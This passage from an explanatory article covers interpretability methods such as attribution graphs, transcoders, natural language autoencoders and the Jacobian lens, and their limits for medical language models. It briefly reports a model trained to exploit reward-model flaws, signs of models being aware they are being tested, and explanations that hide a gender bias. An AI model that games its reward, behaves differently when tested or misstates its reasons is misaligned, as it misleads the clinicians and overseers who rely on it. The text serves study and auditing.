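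Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Their prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which one other symptom to check for. It answered "visual disturbances", and its next most likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned.

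In the graph, features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, which in turn activated features for visual problems and protein in the urine. Pregnancy was by far the strongest input and blood pressure came second. Some features for gallbladder and bile duct diseases, an alternative diagnosis, were also active.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself by forcing the pre-eclampsia features well below their normal activity. The features for its other symptoms weakened, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. This is good evidence, because the model didn't just produce a worse answer. It produced a sensible question about the other diagnosis in the graph. The weakened symptom features count for less, since the editing technique guarantees that some features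 will respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues themselves put most weight on changes in the output. (Suppressing unrelated features just as strongly would make a useful comparison.)

### What the graph left out

The published diagram of the pre-eclampsia case leaves out many other medical features that were active, including some with no obvious bearing on the diagnosis. The case is also a textbook example with one clear answer.

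Lindsey and colleagues include a harder case, in which a 45-year-old man has fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Claude suggested asking about chest pain. The graph contained features for heart failure, which had clear inputs from the swollen ankles and breathlessness. It also contained features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart), but these had only weak inputs from the prompt. Asking about chest pain would help to tell the two apart, and Claude gave a similar reason in its written explanation. But the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two diagnoses.

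Freezing attention causes a more general gap. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph for the answer "B" mostly showed that a feature for text following "(b)" had activated, which does not explain how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Choosing the letter depends on what the heads attend to, so the graph omits the step that Lieberum and colleagues studied in Chinchilla.

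Graphs also show only active features by default. If one finding in a patient's history suppresses the features for a diagnosis, the graph omits that diagnosis, although a doctor may want to know why the model ruled it out. Researchers can add suppressed features to a graph, but they first have to guess which of tens of millions of features matter.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this is hard to quantify, and the estimate depends on which prompts they chose and what they judged satisfying. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so the estimate doesn't mean that they can explain a quarter of what the model does.

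### Rare concepts and the unexplained remainder

A transcoder can only show concepts for which it has a feature, and it learns common ones first. If a disease comes up once in 100 million tokens, it appears about ten times in the billion tokens used to train a transcoder, and adding a feature for it hardly improves the average reconstruction. A large model may still have learned a lot about the disease, because it trained on far more text. The more concepts a model has learned, the more features and transcoder training text researchers need to cover them.

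| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many features as the other transcoder but left nearly twice as much error. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the transcoders also differed in their training data and sparsity penalties, and Anthropic hasn't said how many parameters Claude 3.5 Haiku has. Still, the result fits the expectation that a more capable model is harder to capture with a transcoder.

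OpenAI's work on GPT-4 in 2024 suggests how expensive it is to reduce the error. Its researchers trained autoencoders with up to 16 million features and found that the reconstruction error fell as a power of the computing budget $C$:

$$L(C) = A\,C^{-b}$$

The minus sign means that a larger budget gives a smaller error, and $b$ determines how much smaller. If $b$ were 0.1 (a round number for illustration, not OpenAI's estimate), ten times the budget would multiply the error by $10^{-0.1}$, or about 0.79. An error of 20% would fall to about 16%. Halving the error would take $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the budget.

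When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the remaining error made the model predict text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The information missing from the reconstruction may also include much of the knowledge an investigator is looking for, since rare concepts are the last to get features.

Unusual text leaves more of a model's computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused it. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace the cause of the refusal. Hurried clinical notes might cause a similar problem, although the researchers didn't test any.

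Adding features also splits concepts further. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Larger transcoders made the features even narrower.

### Computing, labelling and reading

Ameisen and colleagues estimate what it would cost to train a cross-layer transcoder on two versions of Google's Gemma 2:

| Gemma 2 model | Features | Training tokens | Hours on one H100 chip |
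|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

The larger model has 4.5 times as many parameters, but training its transcoder takes 18 times as much compute. More features and training tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and the rest comes from the model being wider and deeper. This ratio would change with different numbers of features and tokens, which the researchers chose. The larger training run would take about 160 days on one chip, or less than a day on 200. Once the transcoder is trained, making a graph for a single prompt takes comparatively little compute.

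People's time is harder to scale. Labelling Claude's 30 million features at one minute each would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. Language models can write the labels instead, but people still have to check them, and labels can be wrong even in the simplest cases. The researchers tested Claude on all 10,000 possible sums of two-digit numbers and found that they had misread some features when judging them from samples of text. One feature detects that the model is adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but they had thought it represented a total ending in 5.

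Medicine has no table of all possible patients to catch such a mistake. In the pre-eclampsia case, the researchers grouped features that respond to the name of the disease with features that respond to descriptions of its symptoms. The group may therefore contain both the evidence for the diagnosis and the diagnosis itself, which are different steps in a doctor's reasoning.

Somebody then has to read the graph, which often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows after software has removed the least important parts. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader can usually understand a graph broadly in one to two hours, and that testing that understanding can take longer. Each graph explains a single token, so a 200-token answer would need 200 graphs and at least 200 hours of reading.

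### Models that outsiders can't open

Google DeepMind studied Chinchilla, Anthropic studied Claude and OpenAI studied GPT-4. Each company examined its own closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat the work without that company's help.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that makes attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the graphs, reports that researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have worked together to replicate and extend the method. A hospital could use these tools on an open-weight model, but the results wouldn't apply to a closed model its doctors use.

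This obstacle comes from models being closed, though it often looks like an effect of size because many of the largest models are closed. Making a closed model smaller wouldn't remove it, and a large model can avoid it by being open-weight. Kimi K2, for example, is open-weight and has about a trillion parameters.

### Is size really the cause?

Many researchers expect models to get harder to explain as they grow. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand of them may widen with scale. Venkatesh tested one part of this idea, whether a behaviour spreads over more attention heads in a larger model.

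He compared three models from each of two open-weight families. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values, which are the information the head passes on. In Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven heads share one set of keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention that saves memory. He gave the models three tasks: the "Mary and John" sentences, random sequences of tokens that repeat, and simple facts such as the capital of France. For each task, he disabled heads, starting with the most important, until performance fell by 80%.

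| Model | Heads | Mary and John | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The last three columns give the number of heads disabled. The facts are those that all three models in a family knew. Pythia 160M couldn't do the repeated sequences in the first place.)

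Circuits don't grow steadily with model size in either family. In Pythia, they shrink as a share of the model's heads, from 13% (50 heads) in the middle model to 9% (93 heads) in the largest. The smallest Pythia lost its facts only after Venkatesh had disabled 135 of its 144 heads, so many that they hardly count as a circuit. The difference between the families is much larger than any difference within them, and Venkatesh concludes that architecture matters more than scale.

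The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it appears in the table. If each step in Qwen2.5 disabled a shared set of values, it affected six or seven heads at once. Six steps in the 7B model would then amount to 42 heads, more than the 28 in the largest Pythia, and the advantage on repeated sequences would disappear. The advantage on the "Mary and John" sentences would also disappear. Only the difference on facts is large enough to remain when heads are counted this way.

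Even that difference may not show a circuit for facts. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, both the facts and the "Mary and John" sentences depended on the first layer. Every later layer uses that layer's output, so damage there could disrupt the whole model. Venkatesh's control experiments did little harm, but they can't rule this out because they disabled heads in other layers. Checking whether the damaged models could still write ordinary text would help.

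The paper is also inconsistent about the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which needs one step for facts according to a table but eight according to the text. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in their training data and methods as well as their attention. He suggests training matched models with and without shared values, which would be the right test. The largest model he studied has a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters, so the study can't settle what happens in the largest models.

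A 2023 study of vision networks by Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel measured how well people can understand single units. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activate a unit, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine networks, units were no easier to understand in larger networks or in those trained on more data, and none of the newer networks had clearer units than one from 2014. This counts against the hope that larger networks would become clearer by themselves. But whole circuits may still be harder to trace in a large network, since it can have many more units of the same clarity.

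Larger models may be simpler in one respect. Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs into French and Chinese and measured how often the same features were active in both versions of a text. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese. If a model uses the same pre-eclampsia feature for all three languages, an investigator has to find only one feature instead of three.

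Some causes of difficulty therefore increase with model size more consistently than others. The number of possible connections certainly grows, and so does the compute needed to train a transcoder. A more capable model probably also has more rare concepts to cover. But the number of components behind one simple behaviour doesn't reliably increase with size, at least up to 7 billion parameters.

### Do the methods run, explain and pass checks on large models?

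Interpretability methods can now be run on large models. Patching worked on a 70-billion-parameter model in 2023, and autoencoders and transcoders have since worked on commercial models. Access and money limit the use of these methods, and both vary between researchers.

Explanation methods can be run on large models, but they leave much of what those models do unexplained. In Chinchilla, researchers found the components that choose the letter of a multiple-choice answer but only partly understood them. In Claude, researchers traced some of the steps behind individual answers but failed on most of the prompts they tried. Small models aren't fully explained either, but their circuits are easier to search completely, and a researcher can feasibly test every attention head.

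Checking is the weakest of the three. The graphs predict reasonably well which features matter. Their ranking of how strongly one feature influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effects Ameisen and colleagues saw when they disabled the first feature. The graphs are less reliable on the details. When the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the real one, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences built up over the following layers. This is a particular problem for deep models, because people most want to trace reasoning that runs through many layers.

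Most of the checks in the case studies also suppress a whole group of features and look for a change in the expected direction. Predicting how a model will respond to new patients would be a harder test, like the one that exposed the bracket-counting mistake in OpenAI's sparse models. In Claude's graph, pregnancy was the strongest input to pre-eclampsia, but the condition can also begin after birth. If the graph is right, Claude should be less likely to consider pre-eclampsia in a woman with the same symptoms who gave birth four days ago, unless the mention of a birth activates the same pregnancy features. A hospital could run this test through the ordinary interface, and a wrong answer would matter to the patient even if nobody had seen the graph.

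## What could make explanation work at every model size?

No existing method works at every model size, but since 2024 researchers have greatly reduced the computation needed for several demanding steps. They can record the activations of a trillion-parameter model overnight and estimate the effects of millions of connections without testing each one. Some new methods also describe an activation in words, so nobody has to name numbered features. Methods for checking the results have improved much less.

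### Recording a trillion-parameter model overnight

The most direct approach is to train larger autoencoders on larger models. In 2024, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders had learned from text alone. If this also holds for diseases, one feature could respond to the same disease in a clinical note and a scan. But the researchers acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's computation.

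Training an autoencoder for a very large model requires activations from billions of tokens. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, collected these activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and explains how in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*.

Kimi K2 is too big for one GPU, so Goodfire spread it over eight. To run such models quickly, the software mixes many texts together and cuts long ones into pieces, which makes it hard to tell which activation belongs to which token. Goodfire changed the software to copy one layer's activations into a buffer. The model could then keep running while other parts of the system sorted the activations back into separate texts and saved them. Goodfire also used only finished texts, because a model can process all of a finished text's tokens at once but has to write new text one token at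 a time.

Each group of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, and Goodfire ran ten groups at once. For 3 billion tokens, that takes

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000{,}000}{14{,}000\times 10}\approx 21{,}400\ \text{seconds},$$

or just under six hours. At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of a simple setup, it would take 347 days. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. That covers one layer, and every further layer would need about as much again.

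Goodfire's figure of eighty GPUs for six hours is about 480 GPU-hours, which excludes training the autoencoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimated 3,844 GPU-hours for training a cross-layer transcoder on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The two jobs aren't equivalent, but recording activations no longer looks like the main use of compute.

The company shows a selection of features from the Kimi K2 autoencoder and examples of steering, which means changing a feature's strength to alter the output. It reports no reconstruction error, so readers can't tell how much of the layer the features capture. Rare diseases may still have no features of their own.

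### Turning a feature up too far

Goodfire has trained two autoencoders on DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes features for behaviours such as backtracking, in which the model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. Goodfire published the autoencoders, along with the texts that most activate each feature, because few researchers can run a model of this size.

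Steering worked differently in R1 than in other models. Raising a feature from the first word of the chain of thought failed, so the researchers had to wait until the model had written a standard opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". They suspect that R1 treats this opening as part of the prompt because it was so common in the training data.

The effect also depended on how strongly a feature was raised. Raising some features changed the output as intended, but raising them further brought back the original answer. The output became incoherent only at still higher strengths.

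These results are a warning for anyone who audits a medical model by changing its features. An auditor might raise a feature for the patient's race and find that the diagnosis stays the same. The model may not use the feature, or the auditor may have picked the wrong strength or the wrong position in the text. She would need to try several strengths and positions before concluding that race has no effect.

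Goodfire says that it doesn't believe autoencoders solve the overall problem of interpretability. They list a layer's concepts but not the connections between them.

### Finding connections without testing each one

Activation patching tests connections one at a time, and Chinchilla has 12.9 million pairs of attention heads to test. A shortcut called attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects together:

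$$\text{change in } D \approx (a_{\text{second}}-a_{\text{first}})\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is an activation, "first" and "second" are the two versions of the sentence, and $D$ is the difference between the scores of the two possible answers. Running the model once on each version gives the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients.

The formula assumes that $D$ changes at a constant rate, which can be badly wrong. Suppose $D$ rises by 3 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 2 the gradient is zero, so the formula predicts that lowering the activation to 0 won't change $D$, when it would lower $D$ by 3. A slower version averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. In this example the average is 1.5, and multiplying it by the change in activation, −2, gives the right answer of −3.

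Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a method that needs no gradients from the model. They run the model on many texts and record which features are active in an earlier layer ($Z_i$) and a later one ($Z_j$). Then they look for the coefficients $A$ that minimise

$$\lVert Z_j - A^{\top}Z_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert A\rVert_1.$$

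The first term is small when the earlier features predict the later ones well. The second term, like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder, pushes most coefficients to zero. The remaining nonzero coefficients are the proposed connections.

The researchers tested this method on small transformers whose true circuits are known, and on the "Mary and John" task. On average over 17 tasks, its circuits differed from the reference circuits by 3.16 connections, compared with 2.98 for the best gradient method, but it took 16 seconds instead of 49. About four fifths of its errors were missing connections, so if it finds no link between a hospital marker and a diagnosis, that is only weak evidence that the model has none.

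The method can also link features that aren't connected in the model, because it only detects which ones tend to occur together. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst with one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues think the two often appeared in the same sentences. Chest tubes and collapsed lungs also occur together, so the method could link their features even if the model doesn't compute one from the other. Patching could settle whether it does, and would be practical once the regression had narrowed the candidates to a few dozen.

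The full circuits come from GPT-2 small. Yin and colleagues also used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but only to pick out useful features in a single layer. They mention that another method, which learns which connections it can remove, has been used on a model with 13 billion parameters. Dictionary size limits how far the regression can scale, because every feature in one layer could connect to every feature in the next. Two layers with 32,768 features each have about a billion possible connections. With 34 million features each, as in the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, they would have more than a quadrillion.

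### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in English, without a dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in the place where a word would normally go and writes a few short paragraphs, $z$. The other, the reconstructor, gets only those paragraphs and tries to compute the original activation from them. Training reduces the average error:

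$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

$R(z)$ is the reconstructed activation. For each activation the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely in future. The researchers report the quality as

$$1-\frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs for three Claude models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic also used an NLA in its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the tier above Opus.

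The formula doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. They then checked for hidden codes by translating the descriptions into French and shuffling the paragraphs. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's meaning.

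The method's best result came from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Because the training data confirmed their suspicion, the conclusion doesn't depend on trusting the descriptions.

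Researchers can also test a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a couplet to complete whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Researchers could test the pre-eclampsia case the same way, by changing "pregnant" to "not pregnant" in the description and checking whether Claude still asks about the patient's vision.

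The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, an NLA produced a description that included a historical source the text never mentioned. Descriptions were right more often about the general theme than about specific details, and statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes. That is less helpful in medicine, where a description could correctly identify a collapsed lung but put it on the wrong side.

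Another limit is the amount of text an NLA produces. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a 1,000-token note and a 200-token answer would yield 600,000 tokens of description, about the length of several novels. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped when the information was present throughout the passage, as when a model had invented a result, but hurt when the information was concentrated in a few tokens. Averaging could therefore lose a single "no" in a clinical note.

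### Can a wrong description give the right activation?

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. "The man in bed 12 with pneumonia" will lead a nurse to the right patient even if he actually has heart failure. Similarly, a description could produce the right activation while misstating what the activation does in the model.

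Editing experiments partly answer this objection because they test the effect on the model itself. In one, the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Claude nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and added the resulting difference to Claude's activation. Odd answers became more common than when they added a random change of the same kind. They took this as evidence that the description had captured what Claude represented about the reward. (The experiment doesn't seem to work through Claude's public interface, so outsiders would struggle to repeat it.)

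Šekrst and Geld point out that the edit may simply have worked like a new instruction. Telling a model that even numbers are penalised could change its answer whatever it had represented before. The experiment can't rule this out. A useful control would be to ask the model for an even number without mentioning a reward, and add the same difference. If the model switched to odd numbers, the edit would be supplying new information rather than changing something already there.

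Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on questions with known answers, using Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. One test resembles a doctor suggesting the wrong diagnosis. They gave the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether it had caused the mistake. They then had a language model try to tell from the NLA's description whether the mark was the cause.

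Performance on this test improved early in training and then levelled off, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs were no more useful than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

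This weakness matters less in a hospital than it seems to, because staff can change the note, for example by removing the word "diabetes", and run the model again to see whether the answer changes. They don't need an NLA for that test, but an NLA could help by suggesting which words to change.

Bazzani and Mossing briefly trained an NLA with a language model that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones, which made the NLA's checkable statements considerably more accurate. Longer training made its descriptions vague. Even in the brief training, the NLA learned only from statements that could be checked against the text. Statements about the reasoning of the model being explained, which are the reason for using an NLA, can't be checked that way.

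### Words that an activation makes more likely

The Jacobian lens produces words from an activation without training a second model to write them. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the words the model writes at that point or later.

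The researchers start with a table of gradients, called a Jacobian, which gives the rate at which each number in the last layer changes with each number in layer $\ell$. They average these tables over 1,000 prompts and many positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The activation is at position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. For example, in a note that asks the model to rule out sepsis, a representation of sepsis might mainly make the word "no" more likely. On average over many prompts, it should mostly make words about sepsis more likely.

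To read an activation $h_\ell$, the lens multiplies it by this table and applies the model's own last step, in which the matrix $W_U$ gives every token a score:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For a raw protein sequence, the lists included tokens naming the protein's function.

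The lens takes far less computation to build than an autoencoder because it needs 1,000 prompts rather than billions of tokens. For the smaller MedGemma, the table for one layer would have 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, or 6.6 million numbers. *JLence*, an unreviewed personal project, reproduces the method on open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters, using a single Mac.

The lens is also easier to check than an NLA. Researchers can swap the strengths of two words in an activation, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the answer changes to match, without needing a second model to interpret the activation first.

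However, the basic lens only finds concepts that fit into one token, and many disease names are longer, though the researchers have extensions for phrases. The lens's lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and in the last few layers they mainly predict the next word.

A more serious limit for medicine is that the lens only covers what the model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues find that most of a model's processing falls outside this, including much of what it does automatically. If a model that reads X-rays had learned to recognise a hospital by its metal marker, the word "marker" might never appear in the lists, so its absence wouldn't rule out that the model was using this shortcut.

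### Letting AI systems do the research

Nobody can read 34 million feature names or 600,000 tokens of description for every patient, so researchers increasingly give this work to language models. But Šekrst and Geld note that an automatic label can pass the usual prediction test by describing something that only accompanies what the feature responds to, and then fail on different data. For example, if a feature responds to chest tubes, the label "collapsed lung" could pass on data from a hospital ward but fail on data from an emergency department.

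Language models can also run a whole investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers. It had learned of 52 invented flaws, one of which was that the system gives lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the cause of the strange behaviour.

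Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, this agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. The NLA helped, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts. Success also depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual flaws but not the scoring system behind them.

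The agent had blind spots too. It did better with only the early training data than with all of it. When it had all the data, it mostly searched the later part, apparently because it assumed that bad behaviour starts there. A human investigator might make the same mistake, but different people would probably make different mistakes, while a thousand copies of one agent could all look in the wrong place.

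Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded each investigation as a success or failure. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the model's instructions until its grades matched theirs. That match is therefore no evidence that the model grades other reports accurately. Grading a new set by hand would have been a better test.

These methods can depend on several opaque models. The NLA contains two models and learned its style from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. An agent then interprets the NLA's text, and a grader judges the agent. If all of these models come from one company and learned from similar data, they may share errors. A language model that associates cocaine use with Black patients might not flag the same association in another model.

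Automated research can still be useful, but the final check should be an experiment on the original model, with a prediction that people can read and an outcome that needs no interpretation, such as whether the diagnosis changed.

### Complete understanding or useful tools?

Researchers disagree about the goal of interpretability. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims to help with specific safety tasks.

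Yin and colleagues reduced a classifier's reliance on gender without needing to know how the underlying model works, which shows the appeal of the pragmatic approach. They trained the classifier on activations from Gemma 2 9B to predict people's professions from short biographies. Gender and profession were correlated in the training data, so the classifier could use gender as a shortcut. On balanced test data, it was right 70.8% of the time overall, but only 23.4% of the time for the group it did worst on. The researchers found 59 influential features, turned off the ones related to gender and retrained the classifier. Accuracy rose to 96.9% overall and 91.5% for the worst group.

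A simpler method that picks out a few predictive features reached 95.0% accuracy overall and 91.0% for the worst group, so a new way of finding circuits wasn't necessary either. A pragmatist could use the simpler method instead.

The case for complete understanding is that a model may use shortcuts nobody suspects. Everybody in this experiment already knew the shortcut was gender, but Zech and colleagues first had to realise that a pneumonia classifier might be recognising the hospital. Tools for specific tasks can't rule out other shortcuts, because one could be in the part of the model that nobody has explained. Tests with planted faults don't fully solve this, since a tool that finds the faults researchers thought of may miss others.

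But complete understanding is far away, even for small models. In the weight-sparse transformers, which researchers designed to be readable, most connections still have no description that passes a test. Hospitals are choosing models now, so the pragmatic approach is the only realistic one for them, as long as they don't assume a model is free of all shortcuts because it passed a test for one.

### What a hospital would still need

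All the methods in this section require access to a model's activations, so a hospital can run them itself only on an open-weight model. With a closed chatbot, the hospital could send its cases to the company and ask for the results, but it would have to trust the company to run the methods properly and on the same version of the model that the hospital's doctors use.

A hospital would also need medical test cases with known answers. The simplest are pairs of notes that differ in one finding, such as a normal versus a raised troponin. If an explanation attributes the model's output to troponin, changing the troponin result should change the output.

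A more demanding test would use models with planted shortcuts. Researchers could train many copies of an X-ray model, make some of them depend on the left/right marker, and give all the copies to a team that doesn't know which are which. The normal copies are needed to check for false alarms, since a method that reports a shortcut in every model is useless. The number of copies matters because even if the team caught the shortcut in all 30 altered models, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

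The cases should look like real notes rather than exam questions. Anthropic found that NLA descriptions suggested the model was aware of being tested in 26% of problems on a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Šekrst and Geld think such descriptions may reflect something simpler, such as artificial formatting. Either way, a model may process an exam question differently from the hurried notes it will get on a ward.

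The tests must also use the model that the hospital will run, at its full size. MedGemma's larger version relied less on the X-ray than the smaller one did, so an explanation of one may not apply to the other. The largest models that each method has reached are also a poor guide to how much it explained there:

| Method | Largest model | What researchers did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion parameters | Found features in one layer and steered the model |
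| Circuits by regression | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Selected features in one layer |
| Circuits by regression, through several layers | GPT-2 small, 117 million | Traced connections between features |
| Natural language autoencoder | Claude Mythos Preview, size not public | Described activations during pre-release tests |
| Jacobian lens | Claude Sonnet 4.5, size not public | Listed words at most layers |

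These are all general models. (For open-weight models, the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes an NLA for Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters.)

A hospital that runs the larger MedGemma could soon start testing an NLA on it. Google built MedGemma from Gemma 3, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have trained an NLA on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA also works on lightly retrained versions of the model it was trained on, with little loss in reconstruction quality. MedGemma's medical training may have changed the model too much for the Gemma 3 NLA to work on it. The hospital could check by measuring the reconstruction error on its own notes before anyone reads the descriptions.

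## Can a language model explain its own medical advice?

A doctor who can't inspect a model's internals can still ask it to explain its advice. This requires only the ordinary interface, so it can be used with closed models and models of any size. The explanation, a few lines leading from the findings to a diagnosis, also reads much like a clinical note. Sim and Chen (2025) argue in *Critique of impure reason* that such reasoning would help clinicians work out why their own conclusion differs from the model's.

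A language model can give reasons for its medical advice, but it writes them one token at a time, like all its text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe how it computed the advice. Many researchers still treat such reasons as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed on written reasoning explicitly use it as an interpretability technique.

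### Before the answer or after it

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. It can affect the answer because each new token depends on the earlier ones. Once a model has written "the potassium is high", its next steps can build on that.

If a doctor asks a language model to justify an answer it has already given, the justification can't have affected that answer. The model takes in the patient's details and the answer, then writes text that fits both, as it could for an answer somebody else had given. Fuellen, Jarchow and Põder (2026), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine*, point out that a language model has no direct access to its own computations, so its explanations aren't introspective reports. They treat these explanations as hypotheses for people to check.

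Cited sources can help a doctor judge whether the advice is right, even though they don't show how the model produced it. She can look up a guideline and see whether it supports the advice. She should also make sure that the guideline exists, because the OpenAI model that Fuellen and colleagues used had no web search and often invented references.

### Planting a wrong diagnosis

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons, so they set up situations in which they know one of them. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted biases in questions and showed that models' explanations could leave them out. In an example inspired by that work, from *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the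 woman 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained to reason at length don't always mention what influenced them either.

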